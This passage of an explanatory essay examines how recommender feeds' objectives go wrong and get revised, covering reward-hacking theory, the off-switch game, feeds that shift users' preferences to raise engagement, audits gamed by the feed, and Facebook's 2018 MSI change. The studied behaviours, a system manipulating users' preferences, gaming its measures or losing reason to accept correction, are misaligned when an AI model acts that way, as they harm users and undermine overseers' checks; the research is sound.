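Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimisation that together improve on the starting point, however little information the designers provide. The improvement could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation. They suggest that systems could keep learning people's preferences while operating, but leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

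### A feed can change what its users want

So far, we have assumed that people's wishes stay the same while the system runs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his feed shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Scored by his preferences at the time, the first exposure gets −100 and each later one gets +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him has the higher total from the third exposure on, and the total reaches 2,800 after 30 exposures.

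A designer could try to prevent this by choosing more carefully which of Bob's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make this choice and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | The feed converts him, because his later enjoyment outweighs his first dislike |
| Those he has at the end | The feed converts him, and his earlier objections count for nothing |
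| Those he had at the start | The feed holds him to them even if he has good reasons to change |
| Those he would have had without the feed | The feed can't help him to do better than that |
| Those of the moment, provided the feed doesn't alter how they develop | The feed can do very little |
| Those of the moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait wins, because the loss of trust comes later |
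| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
| All those he might come to have | The feed acts only if every possible Bob would agree, which may be never |

Regular retraining doesn't necessarily help. Once Bob believes in the conspiracies, he will say in a new survey that he is happy with his feed. A company that revises its objective only by asking whether current users are satisfied could make him a conspiracy theorist and then take his satisfaction as proof that it was right. It needs some other standard, such as a principle about respecting people's autonomy.

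Influence can also be good. The same numbers could describe Ana, who dislikes her first Portuguese lesson but comes to love the language. Her case and Bob's are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who behave more predictably when they have certain preferences, which makes them easier to engage. They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. They then trained another that planned ahead but was also rewarded for choices that would have suited users' original preferences, or the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

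| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with credit for the other two | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, partly by moving users towards preferences that most of them hadn't had. The extra terms largely prevented this shift, but left engagement 8% below that of the short-sighted recommender. In practice, a company would have to estimate the two right-hand columns from past behaviour. The method still worked fairly well when the researchers trained a model to do this, although the model's estimates were too favourable to the recommender without the extra terms.

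El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar feedback loop, in which users gradually come to prefer what they have already seen and the company underestimates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 possible algorithms, the company's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on that measure had a true satisfaction score of only 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. The satisfaction formula exaggerates this gap. A perfect recommendation earns 100,000 points in a single round and one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so a few near-perfect recommendations can decide the total.

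Both simulations show that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users' preferences would help the recommender meet its objective, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this kind of manipulation happens in practice. Measuring it is still hard. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), studies of real users depend on platforms' policies and cover short periods, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

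### People disagree, and they learn

Even if nobody's preferences changed, users wouldn't all want the same feed. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, suppose Ben values the four attributes equally and Ana counts community wellbeing double. Ben's best feed is (5, 5, 5, 5), which is worth 20 to him and 25 to her. Ana's best feed is about (3.8, 3.8, 3.8, 7.6), which is worth 26.5 to her but only 18.9 to him. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue more generally that individual preferences alone don't add up to a coherent goal for society. Somebody therefore has to make a collective judgement about values, and some people will inevitably disagree with it.

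Disagreement alone is a weak reason to keep revising an objective, because Ana and Ben could agree on a compromise in advance and stick to it. Each could also have their own ranking, although that wouldn't help when one person's feed affects the other, such as when a quarrel spreads through their neighbourhood.

A better reason is that teams learn from using an objective, and they can't write those lessons into it beforehand. A team may believe that more comments mean better conversations, give comments more weight, and then see the feed fill up with quarrels. It has learned that its formula didn't express its values, though the values themselves may be unchanged. Sometimes people also change a principle after seeing its consequences, and philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and judgements reflective equilibrium.

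Bob would say that he has learned something too. If the company counted every change of mind as progress, it could justify whatever the feed did to him, but if it counted none, it would have to keep its first guess at the cost function. It helps to ask whether people changed their minds because of good information or repeated exposure, though the two are often hard to separate.

### Could a fixed objective be good enough?

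A company might answer that it doesn't need a perfect objective. It can learn a good one from people's judgements, optimise it gently, or build a system that accounts for the chance that its objective is wrong.

The first suggestion has some experimental support. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed objective and improve it in rounds:

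1. They train a system on the current objective.
2. They compare its behaviour with that of a safe but imperfect reference system, and record which behaviour people would prefer.
3. They add a correction to the objective, mainly lowering the score of behaviour that it had wrongly rewarded.
4. They train the system again and repeat.

On a set of benchmarks designed to expose flawed objectives, this method did at least as well as every alternative tested, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning an objective from scratch. An objective can therefore be badly wrong and still need only a few corrections. But the method still depends on revising the objective. The comparisons also came from a simulated judge with access to the true objective, and no company has a true objective for wellbeing.

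Perhaps a learned objective only has to be safe, in the sense that raising it never lowers the true one. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy "unhackable", and show that the answer depends on how many options the system has. Suppose a company can choose between three feeds:

| | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Feed X | 1 | 1 |
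| Feed Y | 2 | 5 |
| Feed Z | 3 | 6 |

The proxy is safe here because a feed with a higher proxy always has a higher true value. This no longer holds if the system can mix feeds at random. Showing X 49% of the time and Z 51% of the time gives a proxy of 2.02 and a true value of 3.55, so moving from Y to this mixture raises the proxy slightly and lowers the true value a lot. If a system can choose any mixture of behaviours, a proxy that doesn't score them all equally is safe only if it ranks every mixture exactly as the true objective does. For a finite list of behaviours, there is always a safe proxy whose ranking differs from the true objective's, unless the behaviours are all mixtures of the same two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception to the original theorem. But a company that doesn't know the true values can't tell which proxy is safe.

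Gentle optimisation looks better. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed, the proxy can rise from 2 to almost 14 before utility falls below its starting value, so a company that stopped anywhere in that range would do some good. Developers can enforce a limit by penalising a system for departing too far from a baseline they know to be acceptable, such as a chronological feed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed objective, as doing worse than such a baseline. That standard is low, because a feed could fall from 20 points of utility to 16.1 without violating it.

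Optimisation is also hard to keep weak for long, because many small launches chosen by the same headline metric add up to strong optimisation. A company that relies on weak optimisation needs to limit the total change since the baseline, as well as the change in each launch.

The remaining idea is a system that is uncertain about its own objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the principles of such an "assistance game". The system aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out unsure what they are, and uses human behaviour as its ultimate source of evidence about them. In a sense the designers have still fixed the objective in advance, because the aim of satisfying human preferences never changes, but the system revises its estimate of what that aim requires.

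*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) explains why such a system would accept correction. Suppose a change to a feed has a 60% chance of helping the user by 10 points and a 40% chance of hurting them by 10. Making the change is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system first asks a person who always knows whether the change would help, it makes the change only when it would, and the average rises to 6.

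Asking is less useful when people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting alone only if e is below 40%. A system that is 90% confident gains from asking only if e is below 10%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that an uncertain system should always defer to a fully rational human, but only sometimes to one with ordinary limitations. An overconfident system, or one that has learned to distrust its users, loses its reason to accept correction.

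Uncertainty can also make a system cautious in unfamiliar situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated objective as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. If engineers tuned a value formula on posts written by people and the feed then filled with machine-written posts, a system using this method could treat the new posts' high scores as doubtful.

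For a feed, the weak point is the evidence about what users want. If the system treats every tap as a considered choice, Ana's impulsive taps on quarrels will make it confident that she wants quarrels, and it will stop asking her what she wants. It could allow for impulse, as the two-selves model does, but then somebody has to specify how impulsive she is. Assistance games also usually take preferences as given. A system that can influence Bob could become more certain of his preferences by making them simpler, much as the recommender in the 2022 simulation moved users towards preferences that made them predictable. If the system learns only from its users' behaviour, it also still leaves out the interests of people outside the app, such as the shopkeeper ruined by a rumour.

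## How can an objective be revised against ethical principles?

As Bob's case shows, a company can't judge from user satisfaction alone whether its objective is right. An ethical principle, such as respect for autonomy, can provide a second standard, but people have to supply the weights, thresholds or survey questions needed to apply it. They then see how the feed behaves with these choices and change either the objective or their understanding of the principle. One round of this work is a revision cycle. The method can catch serious mistakes, provided the company withholds at least one measure of its results from everyone trying to improve the numbers.

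### Which principles?

In *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed 37 works and found six areas of concern: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and the polarisation and manipulation of society. They sorted these concerns by whether a system leaves people worse off or violates their rights, and by whether it does so now or creates a risk for later.

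| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Things go worse for someone | An inaccurate recommendation | An A/B test of an untried change |
| Someone's rights | Unfair treatment, interference with autonomy | A leak of private information, manipulation of public debate |

Using A/B tests to improve a feed raises an ethical problem with each round of revision. According to Milano and colleagues, exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if nothing bad happens, just as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who recovers anyway. They also found that most of the literature considers only the person who receives the recommendations, which would leave out the shopkeeper ruined by a rumour.

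The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues has a much longer list, with 31 values. They combined four earlier collections and refined the result with about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society. For each value, they give an interpretation, an example of how to measure it and, where they can, a design that might promote it. To measure "control", for example, a company could ask users whether they agree with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed". They knew of no suitable design for "progress".

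Many of the 31 values matter mainly as means to something else. Privacy, transparency and control, for example, get much of their importance from three principles that medical ethicists often treat as basic: respecting autonomy, doing good and being just. Knowing this can help a team interpret the list. If a long explanation of how recommendations are ranked leaves users more confused about how to change them, the company has become more transparent without giving users more autonomy. But the list doesn't rank the values, and some conflict. For example, more freedom of expression can make other users less safe.

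### Three jobs for a principle

A principle can be a term in the formula, a constraint that holds no matter how high an item scores, or a test that people apply to the results. For example, a team that adopts the principle that its feed shouldn't make anyone's illness worse might worry about showing diet videos to people with eating disorders.

As a term, the principle might look like this:

score = predicted minutes watched − 5 × P(the video makes the user's illness worse)

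If each minute of viewing earns one point and the penalty for harm has a weight of 5, a diet video with a 40% chance of doing harm loses 2 points. It still beats a two-minute comedy clip if the user is likely to watch it for more than four minutes. Whoever chose the weight has decided how much viewing time justifies the risk. Such a trade is reasonable for a value such as variety, where a little less may be worth accepting for better videos. Each term in the objective also needs a prediction for every item, and the system will exploit errors in those predictions.

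Written as a constraint, the principle might forbid diet videos for any user who seems to have an eating disorder, however long she would watch them. Constraints suit rights, which philosophers usually treat as limits on what one may do to people rather than quantities to add up. But a constraint applies just as strictly to users the system has misjudged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have a disorder, and a classifier detects 80 of them but also flags 5% of the others. The system then blocks diet videos for 575 people, of whom 495, or 86%, don't have the disorder. The company also has to infer illnesses from people's viewing, which may violate their privacy. Finally, a constraint doesn't reward a feed for doing better than the minimum, and several strict constraints together may leave no acceptable feed.

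When the principle is used only as a test, it does not change how videos are ranked. Researchers check every six months whether users with eating disorders are getting worse. They can use interviews and clinical questionnaires, which are far too slow and scarce to use for ranking videos. But they find any harm only after it has happened, and they may not know which part of the feed caused it.

A principle can be used in several ways at once. One is as a "guardrail", which Stray and colleagues describe as a limit on how far later product changes may reduce a metric that the company wants to protect. A guardrail applies to launches, not to individual posts. The reduction must be measured from a fixed starting point. Otherwise, fifty successive launches could each reduce the metric by an allowed 0.5% and together lower it by 22%.

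### How companies do it now

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, looked at cases in which companies had changed large recommenders to serve some value, and found a common pattern:

1. Identify: designers notice a bad outcome and name the concept behind it, such as "clickbait".
2. Operationalise: they find a repeatable way to detect it. Usually, people label a large set of examples and a classifier learns to label the rest.
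3. Adjust: they change the system so that users see less of it, or more if it is something good.

Designers first tried to detect clickbait with simple measures, such as how long people stayed on a page before returning to the feed. Companies including Facebook and Flipboard later got better results by training classifiers on headlines that people had labelled.

The adjustment can happen at three points. During training, engineers add the concept to what the model learns to optimise. At launch, managers measure how common it is and favour changes that improve that measure. During serving, the system removes or moves items as it builds each feed, sometimes after a person has reviewed them.

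The 2022 synthesis expands this pattern into seven steps, using the example of a news service that wants its readers to become more tolerant of other political views. Before building anything, the team investigates how the change could backfire. After launch, it keeps checking whether it is achieving the goal and whether the goal is still worth achieving. Both steps matter here because the plan assumes that readers see too little variety and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. According to *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), large field experiments that tried to reduce polarisation by changing feeds, such as by showing people more from the other party, had mixed results. The news service could therefore meet its variety target without making readers more tolerant.

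In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues criticise current practice as reactive. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and each fix can take months or years. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, switching the objective from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Because designers have to notice a problem before anyone works on it, the problems that affect them and their friends get attention first. Their moral views also shape the solutions.

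They make four proposals:

- Researchers should agree on useful measures for each kind of recommender, drawing on the wellbeing surveys that governments already use.
- Users and other affected people should help to design and run the system. (Who should take part is a question for later.)
- Systems should learn values through continuing interaction with users, instead of relying on a fixed set of labelled examples.
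- Companies should give more weight to informed judgements that people make after some thought. For instance, a user could look at a summary of her past month and rate how well it fitted her goals.

The last idea resembles the monthly summary that Vendrov and Nixon, two of the paper's authors, had suggested in 2019. The third idea depends on people's willingness to interact. At a 2020 workshop described in Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, people who ran recommenders reported that only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjusted a control.

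### Inferring value from several signals

Paid raters can label clickbait, but they can't tell what a particular user valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer this from the many things users do. They worked with notifications on Twitter, such as "User A just tweeted after a long time". Their model treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification and connects it to one strong signal, which they call an anchor. They chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody taps it on a notification they value:

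P(valued | tapped "See less often") = 0

The model learns from millions of users' data how other actions relate to the anchor. It then estimates the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything she did with it. Engineers could use this probability as the objective, so they wouldn't need to choose a weight for each action. They could also re-estimate the model as people's habits change.

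In the model, every notification starts with a 0.5 probability that the user values it. An action that lowers this probability therefore counts as evidence that the user didn't value the notification.

| Action | Probability of value, first version | Probability of value, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
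| Watching a video in the tweet | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The first version of the model implied that watching a video was a bad sign. Milli and colleagues found that people often open a notification to see what it is before tapping "See less often". Once they built this into the model, the results looked sensible. The model could also account for combinations of behaviors that a weighted sum can't. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) if the user had opened the app through the notification, but not if they were already in the app (0.64).

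The measure still depends on its designers' choices. They chose the anchor, decided which actions could influence which others, and assumed that none of a set of randomly sent notifications had any value. They also judged the results partly by whether they matched expectations. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that matching expectations is only one of five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. The others concern whether the recorded actions cover enough of what matters, whether people act for the assumed reasons, whether the measure agrees with other measures such as surveys, and what happens when a company uses it. If more people complain or leave after a feed starts to optimise the measure, the company has a reason to revise it.

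The high figure for replies is one reason the other checks matter. Epstein and colleagues found almost no relation between users' values and those in the posts they replied to on X. Feed posts differ from notifications, and people can value a post they disagree with, but I would still want survey answers before believing that people value 93% of what they reply to.

### Did the change help?

After changing an objective, a company needs to know what would have happened without the change. The engineering association IEEE has a standard for this, IEEE 7010, which collects hundreds of wellbeing measures that might be relevant to AI. As Partnership on AI describes the method, a company measures its users' wellbeing before and after a change, does the same for a group of non-users, and compares the two differences:

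effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Suppose users' average wellbeing rises from 6.8 to 6.9 over the spring, while that of non-users rises from 6.7 to 7.0. The estimated effect of the feed is 0.1 − 0.3, or −0.2. Without the non-users for comparison, the company would have attributed to the feed a rise caused by better weather. But the estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the feed. If many of the users are students with exams in May, the estimate will include the effect of the exams as well as that of the feed.

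Random assignment avoids this problem. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from academics and people with industry experience, would require platforms to run long-term holdout experiments. Each year, the platform would pick a new group of users and freeze their version of the product for at least 12 months. During that time, the group would receive only changes that prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, without raising engagement or revenue. The platform would then compare the frozen group with everyone else on retention, survey responses about their experience, and broader outcomes such as wellbeing and conflict. It would publish the overall results but could keep the individual changes secret.

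A holdout shows whether a year of changes helped, but not whether the feed was good to begin with. If last year's version already made people miserable and this year's is no different, the two groups will look the same. So platforms also need a standard that doesn't depend on last year's product, such as the share of users who regret the time they spend on the feed.

### Three rounds with an invented feed

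This example and all its numbers are invented. A video app's team writes down two principles: people should be glad, looking back, of the time they spent on the app, and gains for most users shouldn't make the unhappiest worse off. Twice a year, an outside firm asks a random sample of users whether they regret most of their time on the app, and how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The "unhappiest tenth" are the users who had the lowest satisfaction scores before the first round. For simplicity, nothing else in users' lives changes.

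| Version of the feed | Users with regrets | Satisfaction, unhappiest tenth | Satisfaction, everyone else | Average satisfaction | Serious news, share of videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.60 | 8% |
| Round 1: watch time | 30% | 3.0 | 6.9 | 6.51 | 6% |
| Round 2: "worth your time" added | 18% | 2.4 | 7.3 | 6.81 | 7% |
| Round 3: constraint added | 17% | 3.1 | 7.2 | 6.79 | 0.5% |

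In the first round, the feed ranks videos by predicted minutes watched. People watch more, but the share with regrets rises from 20% to 30%. The team decides that the objective is wrong and adds a term:

score = predicted minutes + 4 × P(the user would call the video "worth your time")

In the second round, regret falls and average satisfaction rises, but the unhappiest tenth drop from 3.0 to 2.4. Interviews suggest that many of the videos most people find worthwhile, which are about fitness, careers and beautiful homes, make struggling users feel like failures. The model didn't predict this because unhappy users rarely answered the "worth your time" question. Even a weighted average of satisfaction would rise unless the team counted the losses of the unhappiest more than six times as heavily as other people's gains. The team doesn't want to argue over that weight, so it adds a constraint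 that no version may leave the unhappiest tenth worse off than the original feed did.

The ranking software can't measure anyone's life satisfaction, so the engineers need a rule it can apply. They limit videos likely to leave the viewer feeling worse to one in twenty. Stray and colleagues describe a similar method by Singh and colleagues, which penalises a recommender for the share of unhealthy content seen by the worst-affected users. The method reduced that share for those users and on average.

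This round would be harder with real data. People who score unusually low in one survey tend to score higher in the next, even if nothing has changed, so the team would have to compare the unhappiest tenth with a similar tenth in a control group. Since the unhappiest tenth includes only one user in ten, the survey would need ten times as many answers to detect an effect of a given size as it would for all users.

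In the third round, the unhappiest users recover and every figure in the survey looks good, but serious news has almost vanished. The new rule removes reports about wars and hospital closures because they tend to leave viewers feeling worse. The survey has no questions about news, so the team finds out only when the local hospital closes its emergency department and hardly any users in the town have heard about it.

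### Changing the principle or changing the objective

The team is confident that a feed shouldn't hide a hospital closure, but its principle about the unhappiest users seems to have caused the feed to do so. The principle may be right but the rule a poor translation of it, because feeling worse after a video isn't the same as being worse off. The team may also have misread its principle by counting every bad feeling as a harm. Or the team may be wrong about the news. Perhaps people get their news elsewhere and open the app to rest, and the team members are assuming that everyone shares their habits.

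An experiment can settle part of this. The team restores the news for a random half of the unhappiest users but keeps the limit on videos about perfect bodies and homes. If their satisfaction stays at 3.1, the news wasn't what hurt them, and the team can narrow the rule. If it falls to 2.6, being informed conflicts with being happy for these users, and more data can't determine how much unhappiness is acceptable to keep them informed.

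If it stays at 3.1, the team narrows the rule and rewrites the principle so that the feed must not make the unhappiest users worse off but may show them true and important news that saddens them.

John Rawls called the goal of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium. People start with general principles and with judgements about particular cases that they hold confidently when calm and well informed. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep, until the principles and judgements fit together. In the "wide" version, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed, they also consider background theories and facts, such as evidence about how news affects viewers. Stray and colleagues (2021) cite Daniels in support of relying on informed and deliberate judgements.

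One objection to this process is that two teams could start from different judgements and end up with different sets of principles, each coherent. Shared prejudices can also survive it if they fit with everything else. A company may also be tempted to reinterpret any principle that would cost it money.

The team can make this kind of rationalisation harder by writing down, before each test, which results would make it change the objective. It can also apply any new wording of a principle to earlier cases. In the example, the reworded principle still implies that the second version was unacceptable, because videos of beautiful homes aren't important news. If the team's new interpretations nearly always allow more watch time, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious.

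### When principles are vague or conflict

Principles often leave the difficult decisions open. Partnership on AI describes a panel that studied local news recommendations. In the feed for Des Moines, Iowa, four outlets supplied 85 of the top 100 articles. The panel called for a wider range of outlets but didn't say how many would be enough. An engineer following its advice would still have to choose a number, with little help from the principle of diversity.

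A team can use even a vague principle to reject an objective. People disagree about exactly what counts as hate speech, but almost everyone agrees that a feed full of death threats isn't safe. The team can act on the clear cases and collect more evidence about the others.

An objective is harder to revise when principles conflict. Suppose a user who seems to have an eating disorder asks for more diet videos. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to refuse. If the company respects her request, it may make her illness worse. If it refuses, it overrides her choice based on a guess about her health. Asking her in a calmer moment might help, but if she gives the same answer, somebody has to decide which principle takes priority. Making one principle a constraint and the other a term in the objective hides this decision in the software.

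Machidon (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Beyond Algorethics*. "Algorethics" is the theologian Paolo Benanti's name for building ethical values into algorithms from the start. Machidon considers this necessary but inadequate, because recommenders reduce people to what software can measure, and argues that society also needs regulation and education. A formula does reduce Ana's friendships to a number. This is a good reason to use interviews alongside scores, and to allow the conclusion that some things shouldn't be ranked. It is a weaker reason to avoid principles, because a feed without them still reduces people to clicks.

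### Scoring posts against written values

Language models may shorten the slowest part of current practice, in which people label thousands of examples of each concept. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score posts on the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues also used. For each post, they gave the model written definitions of the values, two examples scored by hand, and the post's text, images and links. The model scored the post on every value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed).

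The researchers compared the model's scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model was off from the average human rating by a mean of 0.95 points, while an individual rater was off from the average of the other raters by 1.07. So the model matched the average rating slightly better than one more person would have. But an error of almost a point isn't small on this scale, and the disagreement among raters suggests the definitions leave a lot open to interpretation.

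To rank a feed, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues score each post on values such as caring and achievement, multiply each score by a weight between −1 and 1, and add up the results. If Ana gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on achievement gets 3 points. The researchers showed 141 people two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They always recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature, but did no better than chance when the value was avoiding upsetting others. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They found the resulting feeds harder to recognise when they had adjusted several values at once, although the difficulty eventually levelled off.

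With this method, a team that rewords a principle can rescore old posts and see at once how the ranking would change. The team in the invented example could have noticed the missing news before launch. But the scale doesn't distinguish cruelty from a mere absence of caring. A recipe and a post mocking refugees would both score 0 on caring, so a positive weight on caring can't push the cruel post below the recipe. A scale with negative scores would fix this.

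A better model wouldn't solve the other problems. A post can express a value without doing readers any good, and the experiments tested whether people recognised the feeds, not whether the feeds made them happier. Authors could also learn to write posts that the model rates as caring. And if the company used the same model to rank posts and to judge the results, it would count the model's mistakes as successes.

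### Keeping the audit out of training

A team that revises its objective many times can also draw wrong conclusions from its audit, the measure it uses to check the results. Chance is one cause. Suppose the team tries twenty versions that make no difference to wellbeing, and tests each on 6,400 users with a separate control group of the same size. The best of the twenty will typically look about 0.033 SD better than its control group, which is more than half the measured gain from leaving Facebook. The chance that at least one version will show a statistically significant improvement is 40%. The team can catch this kind of error by testing the winner again on new people, because a gain that came from chance is unlikely to recur.

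Surveying new people doesn't help if the feed has learned to influence the answers. Stray and colleagues compare this to teachers who "teach to the test" once their students' scores have consequences. Suppose the app starts showing "You learned three new things today!" just before it asks whether people's time was well spent. The answers will improve in any sample, even if nobody has learned anything. To detect this, the team needs a different question, preferably one that somebody else asks outside the app. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends external surveys of regret to check whether platforms serve people's long-term preferences.

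The audit measure therefore has to stay out of the training data and the value formula, and it shouldn't determine anyone's bonus. The invented team kept its regret survey out of the formula by adding a separate "worth your time" question instead. If it had trained a model to predict answers to the regret survey, regret might have fallen faster at first, but the team would have lost its independent check. Companies should also compare predicted answers with real ones, but this wouldn't replace an independent check, because it can show that a model predicts badly but not that a question has stopped measuring what it used to.

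Even a separate audit becomes less reliable as the team acts on it. Each time the team changes the feed in response to the regret survey, it selects for versions that do well on that survey, much as a training algorithm would. The proofs that revision can help don't cover this problem, because they assume the reviewer sees everything that matters. The team could consult the audit only twice a year, regularly replace some questions, and reserve another measure, such as in-depth interviews, for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

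The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to publish their holdout results to give them a reason to show long-term benefits, but it warns that they could manipulate the comparison. A platform could make its current feed look good by neglecting the frozen feed shown to the holdout group, for instance by not retraining the models that predict which posts are relevant. Users in that group would become less satisfied, and the current feed would seem to have improved without getting any better. An auditor needs to inspect both versions of the feed and check that the people in the holdout group resemble the other users.

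## What happened when companies changed their objectives?

Mark Zuckerberg promised a Facebook feed that would improve people's wellbeing. Elon Musk promised that users wouldn't regret their time on X, and Sam Altman promised a video app that would improve most users' lives. To act on these promises, their companies needed something to measure, and they mostly chose activity, such as comments, return visits and seconds of use. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also trained its ranking on users' opinions but still judged the results largely by whether people came back.

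### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family over news and videos from publishers. Zuckerberg said he wanted to strengthen the bonds between users and improve their wellbeing, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal company documents. A month earlier, the company had argued in *Hard Questions* (2017), a post about its research, that people's health and happiness depend heavily on their relationships. The evidence that Facebook itself improved wellbeing was weaker. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) quotes him as saying that connecting with people on social media "correlates with long term measures of well-being", but this may be because sociable people are happier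 anyway.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, because he expected people to spend less time on the site. Ortutay (2018) noted in the Associated Press report *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing* that the change also answered critics who thought social media made people depressed and isolated. The internal documents also show a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

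In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) told the public that the feed would now predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends. Internally, the company called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same collection of documents, staff had just over a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback was meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write. The points therefore partly reflected the company's need to get people posting again, as well as what people found meaningful.

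| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report up to 30 points for an event reply, but otherwise the two reports agree. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A five-word comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value, whether it was an insult or a message of sympathy, because the formula didn't account for what the comment said.

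The company used its point system for meaningful social interactions (MSI) both to rank posts and to measure its success. The feed favoured posts likely to produce these interactions, so a post likely to start a quarrel in the comments could rank higher, and the quarrel itself would count as progress.

The change succeeded when judged by activity. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note that Metz describes, people spent more time looking at their feeds in 2018. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, such as in its separate video section. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances.

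But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the most divisive posts were doing best. One about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while posts on self-care and animals did poorly. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new formula. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

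Facebook's own research supported the complaints from BuzzFeed and the parties, though both had self-interested reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that chooses to run attacks would rather not take responsibility for them. According to a Facebook memo from November 2018, links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks, since upsetting news might attract both. Researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the formula rewarded.

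Facebook tested versions of MSI on some users before launch, but those tests could hardly have revealed this problem, because publishers and political parties had no reason to change their posts until the formula applied to most of their audience. Once they changed their posts, people in every test group could see the new ones.

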